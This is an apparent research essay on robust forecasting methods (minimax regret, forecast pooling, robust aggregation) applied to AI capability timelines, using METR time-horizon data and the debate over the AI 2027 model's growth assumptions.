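Units matter too, because the logarithmic rule scores a density, which depends on the scale. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the horizon will be between 16 and 512 hours. If the rule scores density per hour, the robust distribution is uniform in hours and the chance of passing 167 hours is 70%. If it scores density per doubling, the robust distribution is uniform in doublings and the chance is 32%. Both are correct solutions for the same set. Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) gives a general version of this result and connects it to an old difficulty with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. The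 principle assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart, so its answer depends on how one lists the possibilities.

This problem only partly affects the normal example. Switching its score from doublings to hours doesn't change the best report, because the switch adds a term proportional to Z, and the set already fixes the average of Z. But if the forecaster instead fixes the mean and standard deviation in hours, at 40.7 and 32, the set changes. The robust distribution is then a normal curve cut off at zero hours, with a crossing probability of 0.2%.

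New information causes a deeper problem. Grünwald and Dawid, who say they neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, warn that its known conflict with Bayesian updating carries over to their general version. Suppose the forecaster in the normal example learns only that the horizon will exceed 32 hours. Conditioning the normal distribution on this doubles the crossing probability to 1.7%. To maximise entropy again, the forecaster must choose new constraints, because no distribution that lies entirely above 32 hours can keep the old average Z of 5. Uffink argues in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that the rule for turning data into constraints is crucial to whether maximising entropy conflicts with conditioning at all. Seidenfeld found the two methods equivalent only in a restricted case, with a uniform prior and constraints that fix events as certain or impossible.

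The forecaster could also update every member of the set separately. The news rules out 24 hours in Cantelli's distribution, making the crossing certain, but a crossing remains impossible in the distribution split evenly between 16 and 64 hours. The range of crossing probabilities therefore widens from 0–15% to 0–100%, and the minimax forecast under either rule becomes 50%.

Someone planning ahead would have chosen differently. A plan to report 0 if the horizon turns out to be 32 hours or less and 20% if it is more has an expected quadratic penalty of at most 0.13 under every distribution in the original set. Replacing the 20% with 50% raises the worst case to almost 0.25. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals as the difference between two games, one in which the opponent chooses a distribution before the news arrives and one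 in which the opponent chooses afterward. A forecaster who intends to revise a robust forecast every few months needs to decide which game they are playing.

### Minimising regret

Even without new information, minimax loss leads to the same forecast of 50% for the intervals from 1% to 50% and from 50% to 99%, though they describe nearly opposite situations. Minimax regret avoids this because it leaves out the part of the loss that comes from the event's own randomness.

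Under the quadratic rule, the minimax-regret report is the midpoint, (p_L + p_U)/2, as it was for the three trend families. The worst regret is ((p_U − p_L)/2)², which occurs at either end of the interval. For the interval from 0 to 15%, the report is 7.5%.

Under the logarithmic rule the regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the forecast:

p · ln(p/d) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − d))

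This is convex in p, so again the worst case is at one of the ends. Raising d increases the regret at p_L and reduces it at p_U, and the best forecast makes the two equal. Let h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) be the entropy of an event with probability p. The regret can then be written as

−h(p) − ln(1 − d) − p · ln(d/(1 − d))

Setting the values at p_L and p_U equal and cancelling the middle term gives

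ln(d/(1 − d)) = (h(p_L) − h(p_U)) / (p_U − p_L)

The December 2020 version of Christensen and colleagues' paper prints the right-hand side with the opposite sign, which must be a mistake. For an interval from 0 to 0.5, the formula above gives d = 0.2, and the regret is 0.22 at both ends. With the sign reversed, it would give d = 0.8, which lies outside the interval and has a regret of 1.61 if the true probability is zero.

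| Report on the crossing | Mean and variance known (0 to 15%) | Three trend families (36% to 92%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability in the set | 15% | 92% |
| Minimax loss, either rule | 15% | 50% |
| Minimax regret, quadratic rule | 7.5% | 64% |
| Minimax regret, logarithmic rule | 5.6% | 66% |

The logarithmic rule pulls the regret forecast toward whichever end is closer to certainty, since an error of a given size costs more there.

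Christensen and colleagues also treat forecasts that must be yes or no. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a missed crossing a loss of m, and the probability of a crossing is again somewhere between 0 and 15%. Under minimax loss, the forecaster should announce a crossing once m exceeds 6.7, and under minimax regret once it exceeds 12.4. A forecaster who simply uses the normal distribution's 0.9% would wait until m exceeds about 116.

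All of these formulas take p_L and p_U as known, but the forecaster usually has to estimate them. Christensen and colleagues recommend choosing the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss or regret on average over the remaining uncertainty about the bounds. This forecast can differ from the one obtained by plugging the best estimates into the formulas. Suppose p_U is the larger of the crossing probabilities from two trend families. Each probability is estimated at 30% but is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, independently of the other. Plugging in the estimates gives an upper bound of 30%. But the larger probability is 40% in three cases out of four and 20% in the fourth, so it averages 35%. If the whole interval lies below one half, forecasting 35% minimises the average worst-case loss. Christensen and colleagues prove that in large samples plugging in can be strictly worse when the bounds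 have kinks, as the maximum of several models does wherever two models tie.

### A list of candidate models

When the ambiguity set is a list of K candidate models, minimax regret for the whole distribution has a particularly neat solution. Let KL(P_i, Q) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra logarithmic penalty for reporting Q when P_i is true. The forecaster wants the Q whose largest divergence from any candidate is smallest. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) sets out the derivation:

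min over Q of max over i of KL(P_i, Q)

= min over Q of max over w of Σ w_i · KL(P_i, Q)

= max over w of min over Q of Σ w_i · KL(P_i, Q)

= max over w of Σ w_i · KL(P_i, P_w)

The first step replaces the largest regret over the candidates with the largest weighted average of their regrets. The two are equal because Nature can put all the weight on the worst candidate. A minimax theorem then lets Nature choose the weights before the forecaster chooses a report. Once the weights are known, the best report is the mixture P_w = Σ w_i · P_i, so the minimax-regret distribution is a weighted average of the candidates, with weights determined by the calculation.

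This is the redundancy-capacity theorem of information theory. The last line is the mutual information between the model and the outcome, which is how much an observer learns, on average, about the model from seeing one outcome. Its maximum is the capacity of a communication channel in which the sender picks a model and the receiver sees only the outcome. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes this capacity as the radius of the set, with the robust distribution at its centre.

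The regret is also at most ln K, where K is the number of candidates. If every candidate has a weight of 1/K, the mixture's density at every outcome is at least 1/K times each candidate's, so its penalty exceeds any candidate's by at most ln K. The optimal weights do at least as well in the worst case. For three candidates the limit is 1.10, and the regret reaches it only when the candidates have no outcomes in common.

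The three trend families, with gains of 1.75, 2.5 and 3 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.71, overlap a good deal. The minimax-regret mixture puts half its weight on the slowest family and half on the fastest. Its regret is 0.28 if either of those is right and 0.09 if the middle one is. The middle family gets no weight because the mixture's regret is already below the maximum if that family is right. Grünwald and Dawid prove that, in general, the optimal weights fall only on candidates whose regret equals the maximum.

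The minimax-regret mixture gives a crossing probability of 64%, close to the 68% from equal weights. But the equal-weight result depends on what the forecaster counts as a separate model. If they list the fastest family twice under two names, the equal-weight probability rises to 74%, while the minimax-regret mixture doesn't change. The mixture's weights can't be read as beliefs, though, because they would stay the same even if the forecaster thought the middle family was the most likely of the three.

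For these families, minimax loss leads to the same mixture as minimax regret. The entropy of a mixture is the average entropy of its components plus their average divergence from it. Because all three families have the same spread, and therefore the same entropy, the weights that maximise the mixture's entropy also maximise the average divergence. If one family were much vaguer than the rest, minimax loss would give it more weight for being vague, but minimax regret would not.

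The theorem also covers a sequence of forecasts, such as the longest horizon in each of the next twelve quarters. As outcomes arrive, Bayes' rule shifts the mixture's weight toward the families that predicted them better. The limit of ln K applies to the total excess penalty over the sequence, so with three families and equal starting weights the average is at most 0.09 per quarter. For models with k adjustable parameters instead of a fixed list, *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) gives the regret per observation as roughly k · ln(N)/(2N) after N observations, which also shrinks toward zero.

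A forecaster of AI capability already has some data. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) extends the result to this case. The best predictor is again a mixture, and the earlier data update its weights to the extent that they distinguish the candidates.

The ln K limit holds whatever happens, even if every model on the list is wrong. But it applies only to how much worse the mixture scores than the best model on the list. If horizons stopped growing and no listed family allowed for that, even the best model would score badly, and so would the mixture.

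## What does robustness mean when several forecasts are combined?

A forecaster needs complete models to calculate a minimax-regret mixture, but someone aggregating forecasts has only a few reported probabilities to combine into one forecast, often without the data or reasoning behind them.

"Robust" has two meanings when forecasts are combined. Some researchers treat the outcome as the unknown and look for a combination that does well whether or not the event happens. Others treat the forecasters' evidence as the unknown, because the right combined forecast for the same two probabilities can be very different depending on what the forecasters knew.

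### Linear and logarithmic pools

Suppose one forecaster gives a crossing probability of 10%, another gives 80%, and we trust them equally. The linear pool averages the probabilities and gets 45%. The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales it so that everything adds up to 1:

linear: p(x) = Σ w_i · p_i(x)

logarithmic: p(x) ∝ Π p_i(x)^(w_i)

For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities of 10% and 80% have log-odds of −2.20 and 1.39. Their average is −0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 40%.

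The gap widens when one forecast is extreme. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead of 10%, the linear pool falls only to 40%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 6%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, list some of the older arguments for each pool. With more than two outcomes, only the linear pool both keeps any forecast all the experts agree on and bases the pooled probability of an event solely on the experts' probabilities for that event. An argument for the logarithmic pool is that, when all the experts learn the same news, updating their forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pooled forecast.

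### Robust to every outcome

Neyman and Roughgarden's own argument is that the choice of pool should follow from the scoring rule. For a forecast d, let g(d) be the penalty if there is no crossing minus the penalty if there is one. This is how much the forecaster has riding on the outcome. For the two usual rules it is

quadratic: g(d) = d² − (1 − d)² = 2d − 1

logarithmic: g(d) = −ln(1 − d) + ln d = ln(d/(1 − d))

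The quasi-arithmetic pool is the forecast d for which g(d) equals Σ w_i · g(p_i), the weighted average of g over the experts' forecasts. The quadratic rule gives the linear pool, and the logarithmic rule gives the logarithmic pool.

The gain from a report is the weighted average of the experts' penalties minus the report's penalty. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the matching pool has a larger worst-case gain than any other report, and that its gain is the same whatever happens. For forecasts of 10% and 80% with equal weights, the gains are as follows.

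| Report | Quadratic rule: crossing / no crossing | Logarithmic rule: crossing / no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (linear pool) | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.46 / 0.26 |
| 40% (logarithmic pool) | 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

The proof first shows that the gain doesn't depend on the outcome, because matching g makes the pool's penalty change between the two outcomes by exactly as much as the experts' average penalty does. If some other report had a worst-case gain at least as large, its penalty would be no higher than the pool's under either outcome. Its expected penalty would then be no higher even if the pool's probability were exactly right, which is impossible under a proper scoring rule.

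One can read the theorem as a guarantee for someone who would otherwise pick an expert at random, using the weights as probabilities. Reporting the pool is better by a fixed amount, which is positive unless all the experts with nonzero weight agree. The guarantee requires no assumption about the true chance of a crossing, so the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the outcomes.

The benchmark is weak, though, because the theorem guarantees only that the pool beats the experts' average. If the crossing happens, the linear pool's quadratic penalty is 0.30, while the expert who said 80% gets 0.04.

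It also takes the weights as given, and they usually matter more than the choice of pool. Both pools come to 66% with 80% of the weight on the higher forecast, but to 24% and 19% with 20% on it. The guarantee holds whatever the weights, because changing them also changes the average that the pool has to beat. Neyman and Roughgarden show that an aggregator can learn weights from experience. For bounded scoring rules, the average shortfall against the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of forecasts, T, grows. But this requires a long series of forecasts from the same experts, with known outcomes.

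The logarithmic rule leads to a logarithmic pool here but to a linear mixture in the redundancy-capacity theorem, because the two methods limit different quantities. The mixture limits regret, assuming that one of the candidates is true. The logarithmic pool limits the shortfall against the experts' average score for each outcome, without assuming that any expert is right.

### Robust to the evidence behind the reports

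Neither pool takes into account the evidence behind the experts' forecasts. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this is a serious omission. The prior probability of rain is 30%, and two forecasters each get a private signal that moves their forecast to either 10% or 50%. The signals are independent given whether it rains. If both forecasters say 50%, any average of their forecasts is 50%, but the right answer is 70%. Each forecaster's evidence alone raises the odds of rain from 3:7 to 1:1, and the two pieces of evidence together raise them to 7:3.

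In general, for two such forecasters,

pooled odds = (odds from expert 1 × odds from expert 2) / prior odds

If two experts report 10% and 80%, a prior of 20% gives a combined forecast of 64%, and a prior of 60% gives 23%. The higher prior gives a lower forecast because it implies that the expert who said 10% saw stronger evidence against a crossing, and the expert who said 80% saw weaker evidence for one. Someone who sees only the two reports can't tell which forecast is right.

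In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) turned this into a minimax problem. The experts share a prior, and each receives a private signal. The aggregator sees only their reports and is compared with an imaginary observer who knows the prior, how the signals arise, and the signals themselves. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the aggregator's regret is the average squared difference between the pooled forecast and the observer's probability. The ambiguity set is a class of information structures, which are joint distributions of the outcome and the signals. The aggregator chooses the aggregation rule with the smallest worst-case regret over this class.

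If the class has no restrictions, no rule for combining the forecasts has a lower worst-case regret than always saying 50%. Suppose each expert privately sees a different fair coin toss, and the event happens exactly when the two tosses differ. Each expert can only say 50%, although the two tosses together determine the outcome. Any rule therefore has a regret of at least 1/4 in this example, and always saying 50% never has a regret of more than 1/4.

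With restrictions, Arieli and colleagues get much better results for two experts. Suppose first that one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but the aggregator can't tell which expert is which. Simple averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which occurs when one expert knows nothing and the other knows the outcome. The lowest worst-case regret any method can achieve is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, equivalent to a typical error of 15 percentage points. In the case that sets this limit, the less informed expert says 19% or 81%, and the better informed one then either learns the outcome or switches to the other figure. About 24% of the time, the aggregator sees one report of 19% and one of 81% and can do no better than 50%, which is 31 points from the better informed expert's forecast. The regret is therefore 0.24 × 0.31², or about 0.0225.

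The rule that achieves this limit weights each forecast x by its precision, 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of the precision if the forecasts are more than 40 percentage points apart. Weighting by the square root is algebraically the same as using the equally weighted logarithmic pool, so 10% and 80% again become 40%.

For experts with conditionally independent signals, as in the rain example, Arieli and colleagues replace the unknown prior with the average of the two reports. This method combines reports of 10% and 80% into 35%, and its worst-case regret is 0.0260. Guo, Hartline and colleagues later computed a rule with a regret of 0.0226, almost the theoretical minimum. When both experts say 10%, their rule gives a number below 10%. Forecasters call this extremising, and the usual argument for it is that averages are too cautious. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts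 Using Metabeliefs* explains that this caution arises when forecasters have different information, even if each is well calibrated.

### More experts, and evidence that can't settle the outcome

Adding experts can make the worst case worse. Arieli and colleagues prove that, when experts' signals are conditionally independent and identically distributed, the lowest worst-case regret that any rule for combining forecasts can achieve rises to 1/4 as the number of experts grows. In the limit, no rule has lower worst-case regret than ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50%.

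The construction starts with two possible worlds. In the first, the prior is 50%. If the event is going to happen, three-quarters of the experts say 75% and the rest say 25%, and if it isn't, the proportions are reversed. In the second, the prior is 70%, and 96% of the experts say 75% if the event is going to happen, compared with three-quarters if it isn't. So if three-quarters of a large panel say 75%, the event is practically certain in the first world and practically impossible in the second. Adding more worlds makes nearly every pattern of reports ambiguous in this way.

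The benchmark gets stronger as the panel grows, because an observer with thousands of independent signals almost certainly knows the outcome, so this result doesn't mean that large panels forecast worse than small ones. Measured against the best single expert, the aggregator has no expected regret in this setting, because the experts are all equally good and it can copy any of them. The theorem does show that a large number of reports can't make up for not knowing the prior.

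Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, drop the assumption that enough evidence would reveal the outcome. Atmospheric measurements, for example, may show at most that conditions give a 70% chance of rain. In their model, the experts' signals concern a hidden state with two possible values. Each value is a probability of the event, and the aggregator knows neither. For two experts with conditionally independent signals, they give a formula that is linear in the log-odds and has a worst-case regret of 0.0255. No rule can get below 0.0234, so this problem is harder than the original one, where a formula of the same kind reaches 0.0226. The earlier rules they tested all have a regret above 0.03 when the state values are unknown.

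This version is closer to AI forecasting, where evidence may show how fast capability is growing but not whether a particular developer ships on time. Suppose the slowest and fastest invented trend families, with crossing probabilities of 36% and 92%, each have a prior probability of one half. Two experts with independent evidence about which family is right both put the probability of a crossing at 90%. The correct combined forecast is just under 92%, because their evidence can at most establish that the fast family is right. Treating it as evidence about the crossing itself would give 98%.

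In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) assume only that each expert is calibrated, so that events to which an expert gives a probability of 1/3 happen a third of the time. This assumption can be surprisingly informative. For example, two experts forecast rain over a period with three equal parts. Expert 1 gives a probability of 1/3 in the first two parts and 2/3 in the last. Expert 2 gives 2/3 in the first part and 1/3 in the other two. Calibration means that it rains on two-thirds of the days in the first part and in the last part. It must also rain on a third of the days in the first two parts combined, because Expert 1 gives 1/3 in both. It therefore never rains in the middle part, even though both experts give a probability of 1/3 there.

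Calibration usually only narrows down the possible probabilities. Guo, Li and Mu use linear programming to find the decision rule with the best worst-case payoff over those that remain. If the experts are exactly calibrated, the rule's guaranteed payoff is at least as high as that of the best rule based on a single expert. An aggregator can learn the rule without seeing outcomes if the combinations of forecasts come from a fixed distribution. That assumption is doubtful for forecasts of ever-higher capability thresholds, and few forecasters have enough resolved forecasts for anyone to check their calibration.

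### Trend families are not experts

If we treat an exponential curve and a faster-than-exponential one as two experts and pool their crossing probabilities, the theorem about matching pools still applies, because it holds regardless of where the forecasts come from. But the arguments for extremising don't apply, because they depend on private signals, and curves fitted to the same METR data have none.

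Suppose two analysts fit slightly different exponential curves to the same data and both get a crossing probability of 76%. If their results were independent evidence and the prior were 50%, the pooled probability would be 91%. But both results come from the same data, so pooling them this way would count it twice, and the combined probability should stay at 76%.

Trend families are rival hypotheses. If exactly one of them is right, and family k is right with probability w_k, then by the laws of probability the combined forecast must be Σ w_k · P_k, where P_k is family k's forecast. Statisticians call this linear pool model averaging.

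A logarithmic pool would hide some of the disagreement. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of the three invented families is a normal distribution with a mean gain of 2.42 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.71. Each family has the same standard deviation, so the pool is as narrow as it would be if everyone had agreed on the trend. The linear pool's standard deviation is 0.87 because it includes the spread between the families. The difference matters most in the tails. Starting from 40 hours, the probability of passing 640 hours within ten months is 3.2% under the linear pool and 1.3% under the logarithmic pool.

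Human forecasters are an intermediate case. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo mentions private information that points toward somewhat earlier dates. If several forecasters held different private information, there would be some reason to extremise their combined forecast. But forecasters have also read the same METR papers and each other's arguments, and nobody has measured how much of their evidence is independent.

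### Weights from judgement or from scores

Model averaging leaves the forecaster to choose the weights. One option is to let the data choose. Bayes' rule multiplies each family's starting weight by the probability it gave to the observations, which is the same as

w_k ∝ (starting weight of k) · exp(−total logarithmic penalty of k)

If two families start with equal weights and one's penalty is 0.05 lower per observation, its weight rises to 65% after twelve observations. But the trend families fit METR's data about equally well, so their weights would hardly change.

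The best-known example of weights set by judgement comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", and each assigned probabilities to three growth shapes.

| Growth shape | Each doubling takes | Lifland | Jurkovic | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
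| Faster than exponential | 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | July 2027 |
| Exponential | the same time | 45% | 50% | September 2028 |
| Slower than exponential | 10% more time | 10% | 10% | August 2030 |

The last column is a simplified calculation that starts from their figures for March 2025 (a 15-minute horizon at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months). It leaves out the uncertainty in those figures and any speed-up from AI doing AI research. On these assumptions, the probability of a month-long horizon by the end of 2027 equals the weight each forecaster puts on faster-than-exponential growth, which is 45% for Lifland and 40% for Jurkovic.

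Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for that weight. First, METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, half the long-run figure, though from few data points. Second, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

The blogger titotal, a physicist, replied that the weight was too high and that the model had neither a strong conceptual basis nor good support in past data. The recent speed-up might be a blip, or a change to a faster exponential. titotal also pointed out that the superexponential curve becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on the present horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whether the starting point is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

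In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project answered that a much lower starting horizon should go with a longer starting doubling time, which would move the date. That is reasonable, but the date still depends on two numbers, and the 10% was a judgement. But the project said the weight itself should have been higher, above 45%. It agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence and relied on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and growth can't reach infinity at a finite level of computing power unless it becomes faster than exponential. The second is that very long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on them should come in larger jumps.

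The first argument is good evidence that growth will speed up eventually, if such systems are possible, but much weaker evidence about when. Lifland guessed, from experience with coding projects, that the effect would become substantial between horizons of weeks and months. Even METR's 50% horizons have only just reached a work week, so the record contains almost no data from the range that matters most for the weight.

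Weights based on past fit wouldn't have avoided the dispute. One test is to run each curve backward and compare it with earlier AI systems. When titotal did this, the exponential curve looked decent and the faster one looked poor. After the project fixed a bug in how its model handled the automation of AI research, the faster curve looked much better and the exponential one looked worse. The project admitted that the good fit was partly luck. Anyone who had set the weights by this test would have had to reverse them because of a programming error.

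The result also depends on which AI systems are included. The project gives less weight to those before GPT-3.5, since METR measured them on a different kind of task. A commenter on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* wanted to include systems as far back as GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that an exponential or slightly faster curve would then fit best. Both choices are defensible, so even a score that looks objective depends on a judgement about which data to use.

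Since neither method settles the weights, a pooled forecast is much more useful if it comes with the result for each family. Kokotajlo, for example, reports that replacing the faster-than-exponential trend with an exponential one, and changing nothing else, delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential trend puts it in 2030. A reader who disagrees with Kokotajlo's preference for the faster trend can see how much that choice changes the forecast.

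Even a range that includes results for every growth shape can be too narrow. With its central parameter values, the original *AI 2027* model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027 under faster-than-exponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. After two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, pointed out errors and possible improvements, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029, later than both predicted dates.

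## How well do AI capability data determine an ambiguity set?

A set of plausible curves can be too narrow, so a forecaster needs evidence for where to set its limits. METR's data determine the present level of capability to within a factor of about two, and the recent growth rate more tightly. They provide much less evidence about how the trend may change after the last measurement.

### Four families that fit the same record

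In February 2026 Moss estimated METR's horizons and their trend together instead of in two steps, using item response theory, the method that examiners use to score students and exam questions together. The probability that system j completes task i is

P(success) = σ(a_i · (θ_j − b_i))

Here θ_j is the system's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty, and a_i sets how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time, plus a random term because some one-hour tasks are much harder for AI systems than others. Ability follows one of four families of trends over release date. A linear trend makes horizons grow exponentially, a quadratic makes them grow faster than exponentially, a power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off.

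To compare the families, Moss left out one observation at a time, predicted it from the rest and added up the log probabilities. The totals differ by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. Calling this a tie needs some defence, because under the weighting rule for model averaging a gap of 6 means odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. But the gap drops to about 3 points, or 20 to 1, when Moss adds METR's older measurements. Repeated attempts at a task also carry much of the same information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. And leaving out single results only tests how well a family predicts results within the range of dates already observed, while a forecast concerns a later date.

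The forecasts differ far more than the scores do. These are Moss's dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizons) | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
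| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic means are ten months apart at the first threshold and 31 months apart at the second. The saturating family matters more than either gap because it fits as well as the others and, when it is included in the set, the smallest crossing probability is close to zero at every date. Moss's power law could have shown growth slowing, but when fitted to the data it curved toward faster growth. A forecaster who had fitted only the power law might have concluded that the record rules out a slowdown, even though a curve with a built-in slowdown fits the same record.

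Moss's month appears to be a calendar month of about 720 hours, not the 167 working hours that METR uses. In the linear model, the 80% horizon grows from 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to one month in February 2029. At the fitted doubling time of 4.3 months, 21 minutes grows to about 800 hours in those 48 months. On the same trend, the horizon would reach 167 hours about nine months before it reached 720.

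The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss says, because the model treats human task times as known. The public data contain one time per task, usually the average of two or three successful attempts but sometimes only an estimate. A statistician who works with METR said that people had completed only about five of the thirty longest tasks under timed conditions.

### Errors of level and errors of shape

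Some measurement errors would hardly matter to a forecast. If every measured horizon is c times too long, the line through the logarithms moves up by log₂ c and keeps its slope. Every crossing then comes later than forecast by the same amount,

delay = doubling time × log₂ c

however distant the threshold is.

Moss's 80% horizons contain a large example of such an error. They can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length, and the random task gives a much shorter horizon because the hardest tasks pull the success rate down. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two figures are 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes. That is a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, which at 4.3 months per doubling should delay every crossing by 20 months. In Moss's linear model, switching definitions does move the one-month date by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030, and the 125-year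 date by the same amount. Even an error this large leaves the trend linear, though METR staff disputed the size of the gap in their replies, and it may well be smaller.

In March 2026 METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how much such choices matter. The task suite had about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and none took a person more than 30 hours. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system measured at the time and so the one closest to the suite's upper limit.

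| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks, standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Noise in task lengths removed | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, noise removed | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the oddest because better results lower the horizon. The standard curve gives a capable system a near-certain chance of completing very short tasks, so a few careless failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are no tasks to constrain it. Barry tried about ten other curves, including some with a built-in failure rate and some with no fixed formula, and the horizons from the reasonable ones varied by a factor of about 1.5.

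The public tasks matter because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them, mainly machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. Barry thinks the difference shows how much a few tasks can move a result, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. METR's confidence intervals already include this uncertainty and often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

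Those intervals don't account for noise in the task lengths. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates. To correct for this, Barry added more noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%.

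The gap between the first and last rows does not apply to all systems. If it did, it would delay every crossing by about five months. Barry found that noise had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, and that dropping the public tasks usually changed them by 5 to 10%. An error that affects only the frontier changes the shape of the trend. Suppose horizons double every 4.3 months, and noise inflates only the newest one, from 7 h 38 min to 11 h 59 min. Measured from end to end over two years, the doubling time would appear to be 3.9 months, and most of the apparent speed-up would fall in the last few months. A forecaster could easily mistake this for the start of faster-than-exponential growth.

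ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The slope could still be biased if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons would have grown faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

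### Does an hour always mean the same thing?

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with

log(p_j(t) / (1 − p_j(t))) = α_j − β · f(log₂ t)

where f is a flexible rising curve that all systems share. A second version adds random differences between tasks and between families of tasks, and allows for correlation between repeated attempts.

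The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested the fit by holding out whole families of tasks and scoring predictions for them under twelve combinations of proper scoring rules and weightings. Both versions beat a straight line on all twelve. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

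This makes little difference to estimates of today's frontier, but it matters more for extrapolation because it separates the trend in ability from the conversion of ability into hours. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly and rescaled it, the points nearly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line may therefore track ability better than the length of tasks.

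Nobody has measured f beyond 30 hours. A second flat stretch as wide as the first would span a factor of 15. If it ran from 40 hours to 600, a small gain in ability could carry the horizon past one month almost at once. A steep stretch in the same place could hold the horizon near a work week for a long time while ability kept rising. A list of trend families that differ only in how ability grows over time includes neither possibility, so the forecaster has to add them separately.

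### An inflection point that passed

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued for a much lower path in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which they released in February 2026. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier systems, the latest from November 2025:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest in hours per month, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

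The comparison favours the S-curve for several reasons, most of which Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the curve by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted the horizon's logarithm. When error is measured in the horizon itself, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds as much error as predicting 20 minutes for a system whose horizon is 4 minutes. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on a few recent systems. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and its errors are measured on the same data used to fit it.

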